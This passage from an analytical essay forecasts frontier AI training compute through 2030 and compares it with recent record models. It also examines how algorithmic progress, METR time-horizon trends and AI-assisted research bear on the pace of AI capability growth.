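The compute column is the result of formula (2) for each budget. The calculation assumes that price-performance starts at the earlier H100 example's 2.75e10 FLOP/s per dollar in mid-2023 and grows 1.3x a year to the start of 2030. It also assumes 40% utilization and a run of 184 days, which is 100 days lengthened by 13% a year for five years.

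Spending growth slows in the median scenario, though the scenario's description doesn't mention it. Spending rises from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years, which is 2.3x a year, well below 3x. At that rate, the three factors multiply to only 3.4x a year. Electricity is part of the reason. Epoch AI cut the 2030 budget from roughly $300 billion after finding that its first version needed too much power. Even after a similar cut, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training, while forecasts for all AI use worldwide in 2030 center on about 100 gigawatts.

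Most of the uncertainty about the largest run comes from investment. Epoch AI puts its uncertainty about investment in 2030 at a factor of about 300, compared with 3 to 10 for hardware efficiency and training time. The budgets in the table differ by a factor of only 33, but that range is still much wider than the one for hardware efficiency or training time. A forecast of training compute in 2030 therefore depends mainly on how much it assumes companies will be willing and able to spend.

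Epoch AI tested the method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above four high compute thresholds in 2024 and missed by 5 models on average. With data up to 2019, it missed by 8.5. These results are encouraging for the model counts but provide little evidence about the split into factors, because the test extrapolated total training compute directly rather than calculating it from investment, price-performance and time.

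The projection also treats the factors as independent, which Epoch AI acknowledges. Under the formula for the longest run, if price-performance doubled every year instead of growing 1.35x, the longest worthwhile run would shrink from 8.6 months to 6.7, which would cancel some of the gain from better chips. Higher spending can also raise prices. The rental price of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely cause. After that rise, a company that triples its spending can rent only 2.3 times as much computing power.

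The factors can also reinforce each other, since high investment pays for research into better chips. Epoch AI's range for total compute is too narrow if this effect dominates, and too wide if the factors mostly offset each other.

### How the trend has held up since GPT-4

Starting from GPT-4, at 2e25 FLOP in March 2023, growth of 4x and 5x a year gives these projections for later record-setting models:

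| Model | Release | Estimated compute | Projected at 4x | Projected at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 2.9e26 | 4.5e26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 5.0e26 | 8.4e26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | nearly 1e27 | 2.6e27 | 5.6e27 |

Grok 4 was almost exactly on the 4x line, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in mid-2026. The New York Times figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, implies growth of only about 3x a year since GPT-4 and less than 2x a year since Grok 4.

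A larger run may have gone unreported. Anthropic has not published the compute behind its Mythos models, but *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 1e27 FLOP from the chips a leading lab probably had in late 2025. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Mythos 5. The 5x line passes 1.3e27 in October 2025 and the 4x line passes it in March 2026, so a model of that size released in spring 2026 would have been roughly on the 4x trend.

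GPT-6 Astra fell behind the trend even though OpenAI's total spending on compute was tripling. OpenAI trained it on slightly more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. At the $3 million that Epoch AI assumes for a server with 72 such chips, the cluster cost a little over $4 billion, about the same as the one that trained Grok 3. The median projection implies a cluster cost of $12–19 billion by September 2026, depending on whether investment grows 2.3x or 3x a year.

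Better chips therefore explain much of the increase in compute between Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra, with the rest coming from longer training, better utilization or shorter number formats. Labs spent the additional money elsewhere, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they have put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to another very large run. They had reason to be careful, because Grok 4 was trained on a record amount of data but was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

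OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 chips online next, which would cost about $17 billion at the same price. A training run that used all of them for as long as GPT-6 Astra's run would take about 4e27 FLOP. The 4x line reaches that level in January 2027.

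## What compute growth implies for AI progress

Training compute is only one of the inputs that determine what a model can do. Better algorithms, a term that here covers network design, training methods and the choice of training data, let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers often combine the two:

Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

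If training compute grows 4x a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, effective compute grows 12x a year (4 × 3). A new model should then perform as well as one trained with last year's algorithms and 12 times last year's compute.

### How fast algorithms improve

The 3x figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. From more than 200 language-model evaluations from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a set performance halved every eight months, or fell 2.8x a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Even if training compute is growing at exactly 4x a year, effective compute could therefore be growing anywhere from 7x to 21x a year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also give 3x in the *International AI Safety Report*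 and cannot rule out 2x or 6x.

The range is wide partly because researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly and have to infer it from improvements that compute doesn't explain. Ho and colleagues' estimate also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

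Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the scale of the test. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If the gains multiply, that is 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9x a year. But their largest runs used 1e19 FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of the compute behind GPT-6 Astra, and some methods help more in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1x at 1e20 FLOP and 4x at 1e25. With methods like this, the two factors in effective compute are not independent, and slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from algorithms.

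### From compute to task length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how slower compute growth would affect this trend.

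They assume that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C times the algorithmic multiplier A. With growth rates measured in logarithms, this gives:

Growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here ε is an elasticity. If it is 0.5, a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.5%.

For algorithmic progress, they use a standard economic model of research, in which E is the compute spent on experiments:

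dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A's growth rate is λ/β times E's. Growth in compute therefore drives algorithmic progress as well as allowing larger training runs.

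Whitfill and colleagues also assume that labs divide their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as total research compute, R, and the result is:

Growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that ε was constant. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the horizon.

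The test of whether ε is constant used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share training methods but differ in size, so compute varies while algorithms stay nearly fixed. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families. The estimated slope was 0.454, so doubling training compute alone multiplies the horizon by 1.37.

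This value of ε fits the historical trend well. If effective compute grows 12x a year, the horizon should grow by 12^0.454, or 3.1x, a year, doubling every 7.4 months. Working backwards from the horizon data, Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, close to the earlier 3x. But their interval runs from 1.9x to 37x, so the agreement is weak evidence. They also had data on only two model families, and the lines flattened somewhat at the top, which suggests ε may fall as compute grows.

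The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, models reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because models have further to go when the slowdown begins. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone one year away would take two years, and one seven years away would take 14. A falling ε would lengthen the delays further.

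The model excludes progress driven by software alone. Its equation for algorithms includes experimental compute but not researchers, so in the model, AI systems that did research could not speed up progress without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until such a feedback loop takes hold. When they added human researchers to the model, they found that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed staff grew 1.6x a year, and the research labour supplied by AI could grow much faster.

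### Whether compute explains the acceleration of 2026

METR's latest measurements are far ahead of that forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 10x a year, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, models would complete one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) with 50% reliability around September 2027, about six years earlier than forecast and before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins.

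Measurement error probably doesn't explain the faster doubling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

Performance on real work is a bigger concern. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal figures. At the current doubling time, a 33-fold gap would delay a milestone by about 18 months. The delay would be longer if horizons on real work are also growing more slowly, as Naam found at OpenAI between June and October 2026.

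The proportional rule gives a way to check how much of the faster trend compute can explain. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3x a year. If that relationship still holds, it predicts:

| Growth in research compute per year | Predicted doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 3.3x (the earlier trend) | 7 months |
| 4x (OpenAI's total computing capacity, 2023 to 2025) | 6 months |
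| 6x (Anthropic's spending growth of 4x, with 1.5x more compute per dollar) | 4.6 months |
| 10x (needed to match METR's result) | 3.6 months |

The 6x figure is on the high side, because Anthropic's spending includes the compute it uses to serve customers and chip rental prices rose in 2026. Compute growth can therefore explain some of the acceleration but probably not all of it. If ε is 0.454, effective compute must grow about 160x a year for the horizon to grow 10x. If training compute grows 5x, algorithmic progress must supply the remaining 32x, far above the range that Ho and colleagues found. Algorithms would need to contribute less if reinforcement learning has raised ε since Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

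Reinforcement learning had probably already sped up AI progress before 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This was roughly when reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, became prominent. Growth in training compute did not speed up at that time. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures but could not isolate the cause, because labs began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer in the same few months.

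Pretraining progress has sped up more recently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in compute should slow the decline.

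The sevenfold increase partly reflects how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved before. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing capacity at once. At the fitted rates, loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years or so before February 2026 and 0.12 in the nine months after. Averaged over the whole period, it fell only about twice as fast as it did before February 2026. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

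The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from internal data that Anthropic shared with METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3x to 3x. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

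In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI overstates AI's contribution. When AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by only 1.46x, while doubling both inputs speeds it up by 2x.

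In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for why Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Outsiders can't easily test this explanation against METR's, because Anthropic redacted much of the internal evidence.

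AI-assisted research probably helps explain AI progress, since even Tadepalli's estimate attributes a substantial share of that progress to it. This makes forecasts based on compute alone less reliable. But if Tadepalli is right that researchers need more compute to make full use of AI's help, slower compute growth would still hold back progress.

### Whether to count the final training run

Final training runs use only a small part of a lab's research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The share spent on final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese labs. Final runs probably account for a larger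 share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

Final training runs use a small share of a lab's compute, but this distorts growth rates only when the share changes. It seems to have changed in 2026, when OpenAI's total compute spending grew much faster than its largest training run. Anyone who tracked only final runs could have concluded that progress was about to slow, even as labs put more compute into finding better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues use total research compute partly for this reason.

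Ranking individual models by final-run compute can also give the wrong order. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, but probably used less training compute. OpenAI has not published either compute figure, but its loss data are consistent with this, since GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the early GPT-5 models, whose loss was close to GPT-4's. At 3x a year, five months of algorithmic progress is equivalent to about 1.6 times as much compute, so GPT-5 could have matched GPT-4.5 with somewhat less.

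Pretraining loss doesn't capture capability gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reasoning models also do better when they use more compute to answer a question, and none of the formulas for training compute include the compute used for answering.

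People often argue that outsiders can estimate training compute, and that it still predicts performance. Bengio and colleagues report that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In the experiment with Llama and Qwen, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute.

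Those percentages apply only after removing the average differences between model families and benchmarks. They show that more compute helps predictably when the training method stays the same, but not that compute can rank models from different labs. Training compute predicts performance best over long periods, in which it grows a thousandfold or more. Between models released a year apart, a threefold compute advantage helps only about as much as a year of better algorithms.
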